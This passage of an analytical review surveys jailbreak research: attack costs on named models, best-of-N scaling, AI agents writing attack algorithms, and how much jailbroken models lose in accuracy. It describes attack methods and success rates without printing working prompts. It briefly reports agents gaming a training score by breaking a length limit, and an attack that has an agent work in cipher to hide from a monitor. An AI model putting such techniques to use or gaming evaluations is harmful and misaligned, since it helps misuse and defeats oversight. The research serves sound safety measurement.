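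For the next generation, OpenAI has published success rates but no times. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, calls the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large gain against a fixed set of attacks, but it doesn't show whether an expert would now need days instead of hours to break the model.

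### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. For its AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into complete attacks. One pool had 1,000 random combinations, and the other had 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose based on what tends to work.

Testing every combination on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues screened attacks in stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and then on at least half of another 24. They tested the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests in the domain, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak for that model if it succeeded on at least 54 (75 per cent).

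| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The first two models cost less than $300 each to break. The method never broke the other two, so an attacker using it would probably have to spend at least $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for them, if one exists, and possibly far more.

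The raw counts understate the value of expertise, since the expert pool was only half the size of the random one. On Grok 4.5, 6.3 per cent of random attacks and 77 per cent of expert ones were universal jailbreaks, a 12-fold difference. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 1.8 and 46 per cent, a 26-fold difference. The expert hadn't tuned the attacks to any particular model, so a determined specialist might achieve even higher rates.

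Expertise mostly made attacks better at exploiting weaknesses that random search had also found. Both methods ranked the combinations of model and domain by weakness in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Cheap random testing may therefore be good enough for ranking models, even though it greatly underestimates what a skilled attacker can do. But costs from different years are comparable only if the attackers are equally skilled, because replacing random search with an expert would make an unchanged Grok 4.5 look about 12 times easier to break.

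*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* presents the dollar figures as a measure of how hard an attack is to find. They aren't market prices, and they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The announcement overstates the cheapest result. It describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, but in the technical report $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. Most of the universal jailbreaks that random search found worked in only one domain. For cyberattacks alone, the cost was $24.

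The judge probably made the models look safer than they were. On 600 hand-labelled answers, it missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes and counted 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes. If those rates applied evenly, an attack would have to succeed on about 98 per cent of requests for the judge to report 75 per cent. For biological requests, the judge missed about a third of real successes, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67 per cent, too low to count as universal. The errors can't be spread quite that evenly, because ten attacks passed the biological test on Grok 4.3, an earlier model. Still, a finding of no universal jailbreak for biology is weaker evidence than the same finding for cyberattacks, where the judge missed 11.4 per cent of real successes.

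### What the leaderboard says about change

Timm and colleagues tested seven models within about two weeks in the summer of 2026, so the leaderboard is mainly a snapshot. Three pairs of models from the same developer allow a short comparison with the attack held fixed.

Two of the pairs can't be used to measure the trend because neither model in them had a universal jailbreak. These are Claude Opus 4.8 and its successor Fable 5, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model in each pair could be much safer or slightly less safe than the older one, and the count would still be zero.

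Results for the third pair were mixed. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains they found about as many or more on Grok 4.5, and random search found more on it overall. The judge may have affected the biological result, because Timm and colleagues had checked its errors on answers from Grok 4.3 but not from Grok 4.5. They also let Grok 4.5 write much longer answers, though the shorter limit cut off fewer than 0.1 per cent of the older models' answers.

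Timm and colleagues describe improvement over a longer period at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers whose models withstood the attacks. Anthropic added a new layer of filters in May 2025 and OpenAI did so in July 2025. Timm and colleagues say that their own and others' recent tests found the current safeguards much more robust than earlier ones, but they don't quantify the difference, so this is informed testimony rather than a measurement.

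GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks in the same month that OpenAI reported AISI's universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6. These results are compatible because the two groups tested differently. FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance and left out methods that keep adjusting to a system's replies, which Timm and colleagues say can be especially effective against the best-defended models. AISI's experts could adjust their attacks and see the filters' decisions. A model that is expensive to break with a public toolkit can therefore still be broken by specialists within hours.

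An attacker who is willing to use any model will pay the lowest price on the list. If Anthropic and OpenAI made their models ten times harder to break, the average price across the four models would rise greatly, but the lowest would still be $58. The stronger safeguards matter more against an attacker who needs an ability that only the best-defended models have.

### An old jailbreak on a new model

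In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every plain request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. *Security Stress Test* also reports on three simple attacks that needed no expertise in machine learning.

The first attack was the free public jailbreak for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it still worked unchanged. It took about 15 minutes of effort and succeeded on every request. FAR.AI's testers developed the other two attacks in about 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded on 99.6 per cent of requests.

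This is about as clear as a fixed-attack comparison can be, although it covers only one attack. The attack was already public, yet the developer's new model offered no useful resistance to it. The 15 minutes is also close to the ten minutes AISI needed for the earlier system in its pair. Different testers used different requests, so the two times don't establish a trend, but they show that a public jailbreak could still break a system quickly in 2026.

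Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, an older DeepSeek model, and all 50 had worked. Because both success rates were at or near 100%, they can't show whether V4-Pro was harder or easier to break than R1.

### Public contests

A contest can involve far more people than any laboratory employs, and its organisers can record every attempt, which lets them measure both success rate and effort. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, for example, one defence made each attempt much less likely to work, but somebody still got past it.

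AISI and Gray Swan ran a public contest, the Agent Security Challenge, in which people attacked AI agents in a range of situations. AISI then selected attacks from the entries and compared each model's average resistance to them with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The link was weak, with GPQA scores accounting for about a tenth of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097).

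Davies says that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but that the effect was tiny compared with the 40-fold difference between AISI's two timed systems. The contest gives little support to predictions he and his colleagues had heard that models would become hard to jailbreak simply by understanding the situation better. AISI attributes most of the progress to developers' investment in extra training, separate monitoring models and repeated testing. Greater capability can even help an attacker, because a powerful model may decode a disguised request that the weaker model monitoring it cannot.

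Models can become harder to attack over time even if attack success is only weakly linked to capability. In a hypothetical example, two developers have two models each. The first raises its science score from 50 to 80 and cuts its attack success rate from 4 per cent to 1. The second raises its score from 60 to 90, but its attack success rate stays at 6 per cent. Across the four models, R² between science score and attack success rate is less than 0.01, although the first developer has cut successful attacks by three-quarters. The calculation mixes each developer's progress with the large differences between developers.

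Success rates from contests such as Gray Swan's are also hard to compare across years, because the participants change. Suppose 100 experts make 100 attempts each and succeed 5 per cent of the time. The next year the same experts do equally well, but 900 beginners join them, make 100 attempts each and succeed 0.5 per cent of the time. The overall rate falls from 5 per cent to 0.95 per cent, with no change in the systems or the experts. Organisers can avoid this by comparing only people who took part in both years, or by keeping one old model in every contest as a reference.

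### Bounties, prompt collections and incidents

Attacks on systems in everyday use ought to be the best evidence, since nobody has designed the situation for a test. Unfortunately, most records from the field are counts of successes, and a count depends on several things at once:

Recorded cases = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that someone reports

Suppose attackers make a million attempts in one year, 1 per cent succeed, and someone reports 1 per cent of the successes. The record for that year contains 100 cases. The next year there are four million attempts, 0.5 per cent succeed, and the reporting rate stays the same. The record for the second year contains 200 cases, twice as many, even though each attempt was half as likely to succeed. The success rate can't be calculated from the number of recorded cases alone.

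This problem is especially severe for bug bounties, which pay people who report faults. AISI mentions them as one way for companies to learn about new jailbreaks. Reports could increase because safeguards have weakened, or because the company has raised the reward or invited more people. The reward needed to attract a single working jailbreak is more informative. If it keeps rising while about as many skilled people are looking, the work has probably become harder.

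Collections of jailbreak prompts from forums and social media have a similar weakness because they record what people chose to share, including duplicates, prompts that never worked and prompts developers have since blocked. They do show that the materials are easy to get. FAR.AI says someone could find the components of some successful attacks in about 15 minutes with an ordinary web search. Researchers could also use a dated collection to study the trend properly if they ran each year's prompts on one unchanged open model and recorded the failures as well as the successes.

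Developers have the missing denominators, but the figures they publish don't always help. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. The increase may come from catching more attacks or from blocking more harmless work, and OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter approach can inconvenience legitimate users. The figure also leaves out attacks that got through.

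OpenAI gives one set of violation rates based on real conversations. It took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used software to label any forbidden content. It expected about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from the new model to break its harassment policy, and about as many violations overall as with GPT-5.5. But these rates are shares of all replies, and most users aren't attacking the model. If fewer people attempted jailbreaks, the rates could stay the same even as jailbreaks became more successful. The method also can't capture how attackers would change their approach for a new model, because they wrote their messages to GPT-5.5.

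Incident records show that criminals use jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that Russian cybercriminals have used them. Timm and colleagues cite cases in which lone attackers, a terrorist group and state-backed hackers used AI models. Not every such case involves a successful attack on the model. A person planning a crime can ask questions that look harmless, and AISI found that some systems answered openly malicious ones. A rise in AI-assisted crime could therefore come from more capable models, more users or missing safeguards, without any improvement in jailbreaking.

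## Experiments on attacker computing power and on attacks designed by AI

If a red team breaks this year's system faster than last year's, it may have a better method, more computing power or a weaker target. Controlled experiments change one of these and keep the others constant. They can show what would make attacks more successful, but not whether attacks outside the laboratory have already become more successful for that reason.

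### How success grows with computing power

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the target model, the attacker's computing power and the amount of defensive training. The study comes from FAR.AI and appeared in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

Most of its targets were language models converted into classifiers, for example to decide whether an email is spam. As with the image classifiers, attacks on these models can be scored without a judge. The targets included ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The classifiers were tested on six tasks, and a seventh test used StrongREJECT's harmful requests. For the classifiers, the success rate is calculated only over inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack.

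Each of the three attacks adds a short string of text to the input. One adds random text, and the other two, GCG and BEAST, search for text that works.

Among models without safety training, larger ones weren't reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded on almost every input against the smallest Pythia model and on fewer than 20 per cent against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about 50 times smaller. Size made no apparent difference when the task was to say which of two words is longer. On the harmful requests, larger Qwen models resisted better, probably because those models already had safety training.

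More computing power helped the attacker much more consistently. The success rate rose smoothly with the attacker's computing power for every kind of attack and model size.

The study plots these results on logarithmic scales, where each equal step multiplies a quantity, so one step to the right might mean ten times as much computation. It expresses attack effort as a fraction of the computation used in the model's original training, so 10⁻⁶ means a millionth. On the graph for Pythia and spam, an attack using that fraction succeeded on 50 per cent of inputs. Training the largest Pythia model took about 2 × 10²² operations, so a millionth of that is about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations for each input attacked.

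The vertical scale is stretched too, so that each equal step multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. A straight line on such a graph therefore doesn't mean a steady gain in percentage points. If each tenfold increase in computation multiplied the odds by ten, a success rate of 10 per cent would rise to 53 per cent, then 92, then 99.

### What defensive training costs each side

Howe and colleagues then gave the classifiers adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved.

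On the spam task, adversarial training equal to 0.001 per cent of the original training cut the attack success rate at 10⁻⁶ from 50 per cent to under 10 per cent.

The study measures how much computing power an attacker needs to succeed on 2 per cent of inputs as the defender trains more. At every model size, the attacker's computing power grew proportionally more slowly than the defender's, which appears as a line with a slope below 1 on a graph with two logarithmic scales. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much computing power would force the attacker to use only twice as much. So if both sides double their computing power, attacks succeed more often.

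This favours the attacker, but the slope compares how fast each side's compute grows, not how large the amounts are. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker in this study has to use compute again for every input. In the spam example, the extra training took as much compute as attacking ten inputs at a strength of 10⁻⁶. Disguising 1,000 emails at that strength would take 100 times as much compute as the extra training, and fewer than 100 would get through. The comparison looks much better for a jailbreaker who needs only one answer or can reuse a universal jailbreak.

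Larger models also shifted the balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if this trend continues, a large enough model with adversarial training could eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend. They are extrapolating from models that were small even by 2024 standards. Adversarial training against GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack, but it didn't reliably protect any of them when the attacker placed the added text at the start of the input instead of the end.

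Results from Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that size protects a model against some attacks more than others. From the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to the one with 7 billion, the computation needed to achieve half of the attack goals rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for an attack that uses ready-made templates. Much of the 20-fold rise may come from the extra computation needed to run a model 14 times as large, since GCG runs the target model many times at each step.

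Further training by the developer doesn't always make a model harder to attack, either. The template attack achieved 50 per cent of goals within ten steps after the first of Tulu 3's later training stages, and 90 per cent after the last. After safety training on another model, Qwen3-4B, an attack that keeps revising its prompt achieved 75 per cent of goals, down from 98 per cent, but GCG achieved 67 per cent, up from 36 per cent.

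### The power law in repeated attempts

An attacker can also use computing power to make more tries. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly altered each of 159 harmful requests, trying up to 10,000 versions until the model complied. They checked apparent successes by hand. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request worked 0.6 per cent of the time. The attack succeeded on 41 per cent of requests with 100 tries at each and on 78 per cent with 10,000.

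Across many models, the results roughly followed a power law, where N is the number of tries per goal:

−log(ASR) = *a* × N^(−*b*)

The left-hand side is zero when the attack succeeds on every goal, so it measures how far the attack is from complete success. A curve through the two Claude results has *a* ≈ 3.2 and *b* ≈ 0.28, using natural logarithms. The table extends this curve.

| Tries per goal | Measured ASR of goals (%) | ASR on the curve (%) |
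|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41 | 41 |
| 1,000 | – | 62 |
| 10,000 | 78 | 78 |
| 100,000 | – | 88 |
| 1,000,000 | – | 93 |

Each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves the remaining distance on the logarithmic measure, so the gains shrink from 21 points to five. If the price of computing halved, an attacker who could afford 10,000 tries could afford 20,000, and the success rate would rise from 78 per cent to about 81.

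The curve rises more slowly than the best-of-K formula predicts for a single goal, because some goals are much harder than others.

Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 tries to forecast results at 7,200 or 10,000 tries. Their forecasts missed by 4.6 percentage points on average across text, image and audio attacks, and tended to be too low where the final rate was high. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law, and also disputes a later finding that growth speeds up and becomes exponential after very many tries. When the set of requests is limited, only a few hard ones eventually remain, and the curve starts to resemble the formula for a single goal. The apparent speed-up may therefore come from the size of the test set. This makes forecasts far beyond the measured range, such as the last two rows of the table, less trustworthy.

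A better method can save an attacker far more than cheaper computing. When Hughes and colleagues combined their attack with another published one, they needed 274 tries instead of about 6,000 to achieve 74 per cent of goals on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Computing would have to become about 22 times cheaper to save the attacker as much.

### Stronger models as attackers and as targets

Many jailbreaks now use one language model to write prompts against another. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They removed the safeguards from 22 open models so that the models would act as attackers, and set them against 29 targets using four published methods. Each attack had up to 25 tries at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and the researchers kept the result of the best method for each pair.

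Models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, were better attackers, and they were also harder to attack. What mattered most was the gap between the two scores. Panfilov and colleagues first convert each score into log-odds, written logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and subtract the target's from the attacker's. Their median trend across targets is then:

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

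The next table applies the formula to invented exam scores.

| Attacker's score (%) | Target's score (%) | Predicted ASR of goals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 31 |
| 70 | 50 | 66 |
| 50 | 70 | 9 |
| 70 | 70 | 31 |

A better attacker more than doubles the success rate against the old target, while the old attacker's rate falls by more than two-thirds against a better target. If both improve equally, the rate stays at 31 per cent. On this evidence, stronger attacker models don't by themselves make attacks on current systems more successful. Success depends on how far the models available to attackers lag behind the models they target. Open models matter most because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, and Panfilov and colleagues warn that each stronger open model puts existing systems at greater risk.

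The link between capability and robustness is weaker than the formula implies. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their capability scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median trend. More capable targets also tend to be newer and to have had more safety work, so the study can't show that capability itself protects them. In AISI's public contest, where people wrote the attacks, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

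The study also forecasts that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. It treats a person as an attacker with an exam score of 89.8 per cent. Under the formula, such an attacker would achieve about 11 per cent of goals against a model that scored 95 per cent. But an exam score is a doubtful measure of jailbreaking skill, and people reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, which the automated attacks did not do. In July 2026, AISI's experts were still finding universal jailbreaks within hours.

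### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

In Panfilov and colleagues' tests, the attacking models wrote prompts using methods that people had invented. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents tried to devise better methods. The agents had 33 published attack algorithms and their results to work from. They wrote a new algorithm, tested it within a fixed limit on computation, studied the outcome and tried again, usually about 100 times.

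The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. Claude Opus 4.6 developed algorithms using one harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 requests it hadn't seen. The best published algorithm got 47.5 per cent of these requests past the filter. The best algorithms from two independent runs of the agent got 75 per cent and 80 per cent past it.

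With 40 requests, the 32.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 20 points. The gap may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the version from each run with the highest success rate on those same 40 requests. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain an improvement that appeared in both runs.

A second experiment tested whether the agents' algorithms worked on a model they had not been developed against. The agents developed them on three older open models, where the task was to make the model produce random text. The researchers then used the algorithms for prompt injection against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, which its developers had trained to resist such attacks. The agents' best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82 per cent for the best published algorithm. The researchers had also tried to improve 25 of the published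 algorithms by automatically tuning their settings, with 100 trials each.

Nasr and colleagues had already achieved 96 per cent of their goals against MetaSecAlign in a different test, so the defence was known to be vulnerable before the agents attacked it. The agents produced a stronger general-purpose algorithm that used the same amount of computing to run each attack, not counting the computing they used to design it.

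The agents depended heavily on earlier human research. Training loss measures how far the attacked model is from producing the text the attacker wants, so lower is better. With the full library, the best loss was 0.12 for Opus 4.6 and 1.06 for GPT-5.5. When the researchers withheld the library and supplied only GCG, the best losses were 2.12 and 6.03, respectively. These losses don't show how many attacks would have failed. Both agents could still search the internet, so the experiment probably understates how much they depended on published work.

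Most of the progress came from combining existing algorithms and adjusting their settings. *Claudini* found few new ideas, and nothing fundamentally new. The agents also cheated at times. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began to exceed the length limit and search for lucky random starting points. This improved its training score but not its results on unseen requests.

Kimi K2.6, an open model, did about as well as Opus 4.6, so a developer of commercial models couldn't keep this ability from attackers by refusing to help them. However, all of these algorithms need access to the target's parameters, so they threaten open models directly, and closed commercial systems only if the resulting attacks also work on those systems.

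### Agents against published defences

A harder test is to give an agent somebody else's defence and ask it to find the flaw. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 working implementations of published defences for image classifiers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent breaks a defence if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

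| Agent's model | Published defences broken (%) | Course exercises broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 79 |
| Best combination of agents | 37 | 87 |

Agents using Claude Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the same published defences as agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two models scored almost the same on the exercises, so a test that used only tidy code would have missed most of the improvement.

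Even 37 per cent is far below the success rate of human experts in the studies described earlier, who defeated 19 of 21 defences and then all 13 in another group. Much of the agents' difficulty was with software. In the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that it didn't have. An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so an attacker could afford many failed attempts. The latest figures are from July 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now. Published attacks on some of the defences could have been in a model's training data, though giving the early agents the attack paper didn't help them much.

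Automated attacks on language-model agents have had mixed results. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates prompt injections automatically and compares them with fixed ones. In one set of scenarios with GPT-4o mini as the target, its attacks raised the success rate from 6.6 to 14.8 per cent against the filter PIGuard, and from 8.2 to 19.1 per cent against Protect AI's filter. They made little difference against two other defences, Progent and ROPE.

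*AgentDyn* (2026) found that attacks written by hand for its scenarios succeeded in only 2.1 per cent of cases against GPT-5 Mini, 5.6 per cent against GPT-5.1 and 3.0 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4.5. It concludes that attacks currently lag behind defences. But Nasr and colleagues' search achieved 75 per cent of its goals against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, in other scenarios and with up to 800 queries each. The low rates in *AgentDyn* may therefore be due more to weak attacks than to robust models.

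### Whether cheaper computing favours the attacker

Cheaper computing and better attacker models can only help the attacker if the target never changes. An open model released in 2024 still has the weaknesses it had at release, while the tools for finding them keep improving.

Developers of current systems also benefit from these advances. They can run attack-writing agents before release and train the model on what the agents find, and *Claudini* argues that every new defence should have to survive such a test. The developer of a commercial system also has full access to its parameters, which outsiders lack. But an attacker needs only one method that the developer missed, and Howe and colleagues' results show that defensive training can fail badly against an attack that differs from the ones in training.

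Developers can also use more computation when the model answers. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks succeeded less often when the target used more computation for reasoning. But developers have to pay for that reasoning on ordinary requests too, because they can't know in advance which requests are attacks. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, an extra cent of computation per message costs the developer $100 per attack. Cheaper computing lowers costs for both developers and attackers.

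Cheaper computing therefore doesn't imply that attacks on current systems will succeed more often. To measure the net effect, researchers could give attackers the same budget each year to spend on the best models and computing available, and record how many goals they achieve against that year's systems. None of these experiments used this design.

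## How useful the output of a successful attack is

A higher success rate doesn't always give attackers more useful answers. Many jailbreaks disguise a request or bury it in distracting text, and a model that complies may then make mistakes it wouldn't have made if asked plainly. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax.

It is hard to measure how much a jailbreak worsens a model's answers to harmful requests. Only an expert can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and even an expert can't say whether the same model without safeguards would have given better instructions. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, then jailbreaking those models.

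### Forbidden arithmetic

Nikolić and colleagues produced the refusals in three ways. They instructed some models not to answer questions on a topic, such as mathematics or biology, and trained others to refuse such questions. They also reworded school arithmetic to sound criminal ("1 bomb + 1 bomb") and relied on the models' ordinary safeguards to refuse it. To check that the strange wording alone wasn't causing mistakes, they wrote a harmless version of each reworded question, about things like unicorns, and kept only the questions whose harmless version the model answered correctly.

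They then tried eight jailbreaks and calculated:

Jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

Normal accuracy is the model's score before anyone makes it refuse. Accuracy under the jailbreak counts only the questions that the model answers, so refusals don't affect the tax. If a model gets 80 per cent of questions right normally and 60 per cent when jailbroken, the tax is 25 per cent.

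Llama 3.1 70B normally gets 93.9 per cent of a set of school word problems right. When instructed to refuse mathematics, it refused 99.6 per cent of them. PAIR, the attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt, could still get answers, but only about 8 per cent of them were right, a relative drop in accuracy (or "tax") of 91 per cent. Accuracy fell this far even though Nikolić and colleagues had told PAIR to leave the question unchanged and rewrite only the text around it.

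Other attacks caused almost no loss of accuracy. An instruction cancelling the ban restored the model's full accuracy, which shows that the ban hadn't damaged its knowledge. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, also preserved most of the accuracy, though it succeeded on fewer than 20 per cent of the biology questions. Across all the attacks, success rate and tax had no clear relationship, so a ranking by ASR is a poor guide to which attack gives the best answers.

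Jailbreaks also reduced accuracy when they bypassed a commercial model's own safeguards. PAIR and a related attack, TAP, got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99 per cent of the criminal-sounding problems, but jailbreaks cut its accuracy by up to 26 per cent.

### Smaller losses in more capable models

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax wasn't lower for larger models. For most attacks, it was about the same on Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion with newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five multiple-choice science tests, mostly in biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards, including bug-bounty hunters and government red teams. For each jailbreak,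 the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might.

The table averages the published scores over the five tests. The loss is the average of the five percentage losses.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak (%) | Average accuracy under 28 jailbreaks (%) | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 33.1 |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9 | 51.9 | 24.3 |
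| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2 | 57.3 | 18.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6 | 68.4 | 11.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 11.4 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6 | 76.5 | 7.7 |

The models are ordered by capability rather than release date, and Haiku 4.5 is newer than Sonnet 4. The loss was nearly the same for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 until the newer model had more time to think. But a jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking outscored an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on every test, so an attacker would get better answers by jailbreaking the newer model than by using the older one with no safeguards.

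Stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken, partly because they can read disguised requests. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 hide the question in a cipher, and Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers typically reduced the accuracy of models stronger than Haiku 4.5 by less than a tenth, though one reduced it by 10 to 14 per cent.

The averages also include many attacks that current filters stop. An attacker would care more about the ones that get through, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack from AISI. Zhu and colleagues tested it with 25 harmful biology requests on each of three protected models, and between 92 and 100 per cent of the requests got past Anthropic's filter. Under the same attack, the models lost less than 5 per cent of their accuracy on the science tests. Some elaborate ciphers also got past the filter more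 than half the time, but they reduced the models' accuracy by about a third.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse. Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate this finding, because it removes an argument for the safety of the company's models. The finding also fits AISI's observation that jailbroken systems answer almost as accurately as unprotected ones.

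### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference between the studies is the models. Even the largest Llama 3.1 model is much weaker than Opus 4.6, and the tax may start to shrink only above a certain level of ability. The attacks also differ. PAIR and TAP caused some of the largest losses in the 2025 study, but the 2026 study included neither. Its 28 jailbreaks all insert the question into a fixed template. PAIR might still ruin a current model's answers, but nobody has published a test of this.

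The measured tax also depends on whether the test is multiple-choice. Guessing on a four-option test gives a score of about 25 per cent, so a jailbreak that left Llama 3.1 70B guessing on the biology questions would cut its score from 79.2 per cent to 25, a tax of only 68 per cent. On arithmetic questions without answer options, the tax can approach 100 per cent. All five tests in the 2026 study were multiple-choice, which makes large losses look smaller. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science, jailbreaks cut Haiku 4.5's score from 64.6 to 39.1 per cent. That is a loss of 39 per cent by the usual formula, but 64 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the two figures are 6 and 8 per cent. Correcting for guessing therefore strengthens the finding that better models lose less, and shows that weak models lose more than the table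 suggests.

The studies also disagree about whether the tax is larger on harder questions. Nikolić and colleagues found no increase as mathematics problems got harder. Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 21.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning helps most, compared with 12.0 per cent on a test that mainly requires recall. They call this pattern suggestive because five tests are too few to separate the effect of reasoning from other differences, such as the length of the questions.

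### Fewer successes, more correct answers

If a success means any answer other than a refusal, the share of forbidden questions that an attacker gets answered correctly is:

Correct answers = ASR of goals × normal accuracy × (1 − jailbreak tax)

In this invented example, an attacker puts 100 forbidden questions to an older model and to its successor, with one try at each.

| | Older model | Newer model |
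|---|---|---|
| ASR of goals (%) | 60 | 30 |
| Normal accuracy (%) | 50 | 90 |
| Jailbreak tax (%) | 50 | 10 |
| Accuracy when jailbroken (%) | 25 | 81 |
| Correct answers out of 100 questions | 15 | 24 |

The success rate has halved, and a safety benchmark would correctly show that the newer model refuses more often. But the attacker gets nine more correct answers from the newer model, and can trust its answers more because four in five are right, compared with one in four from the older model. An attacker who couldn't recognise a correct answer would have had to test or discard the older model's 45 wrong ones.

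The measured accuracies in the Claude study imply that this could happen with real models. Average accuracy under a jailbreak was 40.8 per cent for Haiku 4.5 and 76.5 per cent for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. The ASR for Opus 4.6 would have to be 47 per cent lower than Haiku 4.5's for attacks on the two models to produce the same number of correct answers. Roughly half of the difference in accuracy comes from Opus 4.6's higher accuracy without a jailbreak, and the other half from its smaller loss of accuracy under one. If Opus 4.6 had lost a third of its accuracy, as Haiku 4.5 did, it would have scored about 56 per cent.

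The formula would count some failures twice if the ASR came from a strict judge, because a judge that requires a complete answer has already marked some of the bad answers as failures.

### From test scores to harmful projects

Correct answers on a biology test don't show that a model can help someone build a working weapon. Harmful projects usually have many steps, and small losses of accuracy add up over them. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would complete a ten-step project without a mistake 35 per cent of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy to 80 per cent a step, a relative loss of only 11 per cent, its chance of completing all ten steps without a mistake falls to 11 per cent. An attacker who can spot mistakes and ask again would do better.

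Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this kind, in which a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training worked as an agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks cut its score by 40 per cent on average, compared with 8 to 15 per cent for the same model on the question-and-answer tests. The result is hard to interpret because the agent reverted to plain text in a quarter to three-quarters of its turns, although the researchers wanted it to work in cipher so that a monitor couldn't read its work. A better-designed attack might preserve more of the agent's ability, or might reduce it further by keeping the agent in cipher throughout.

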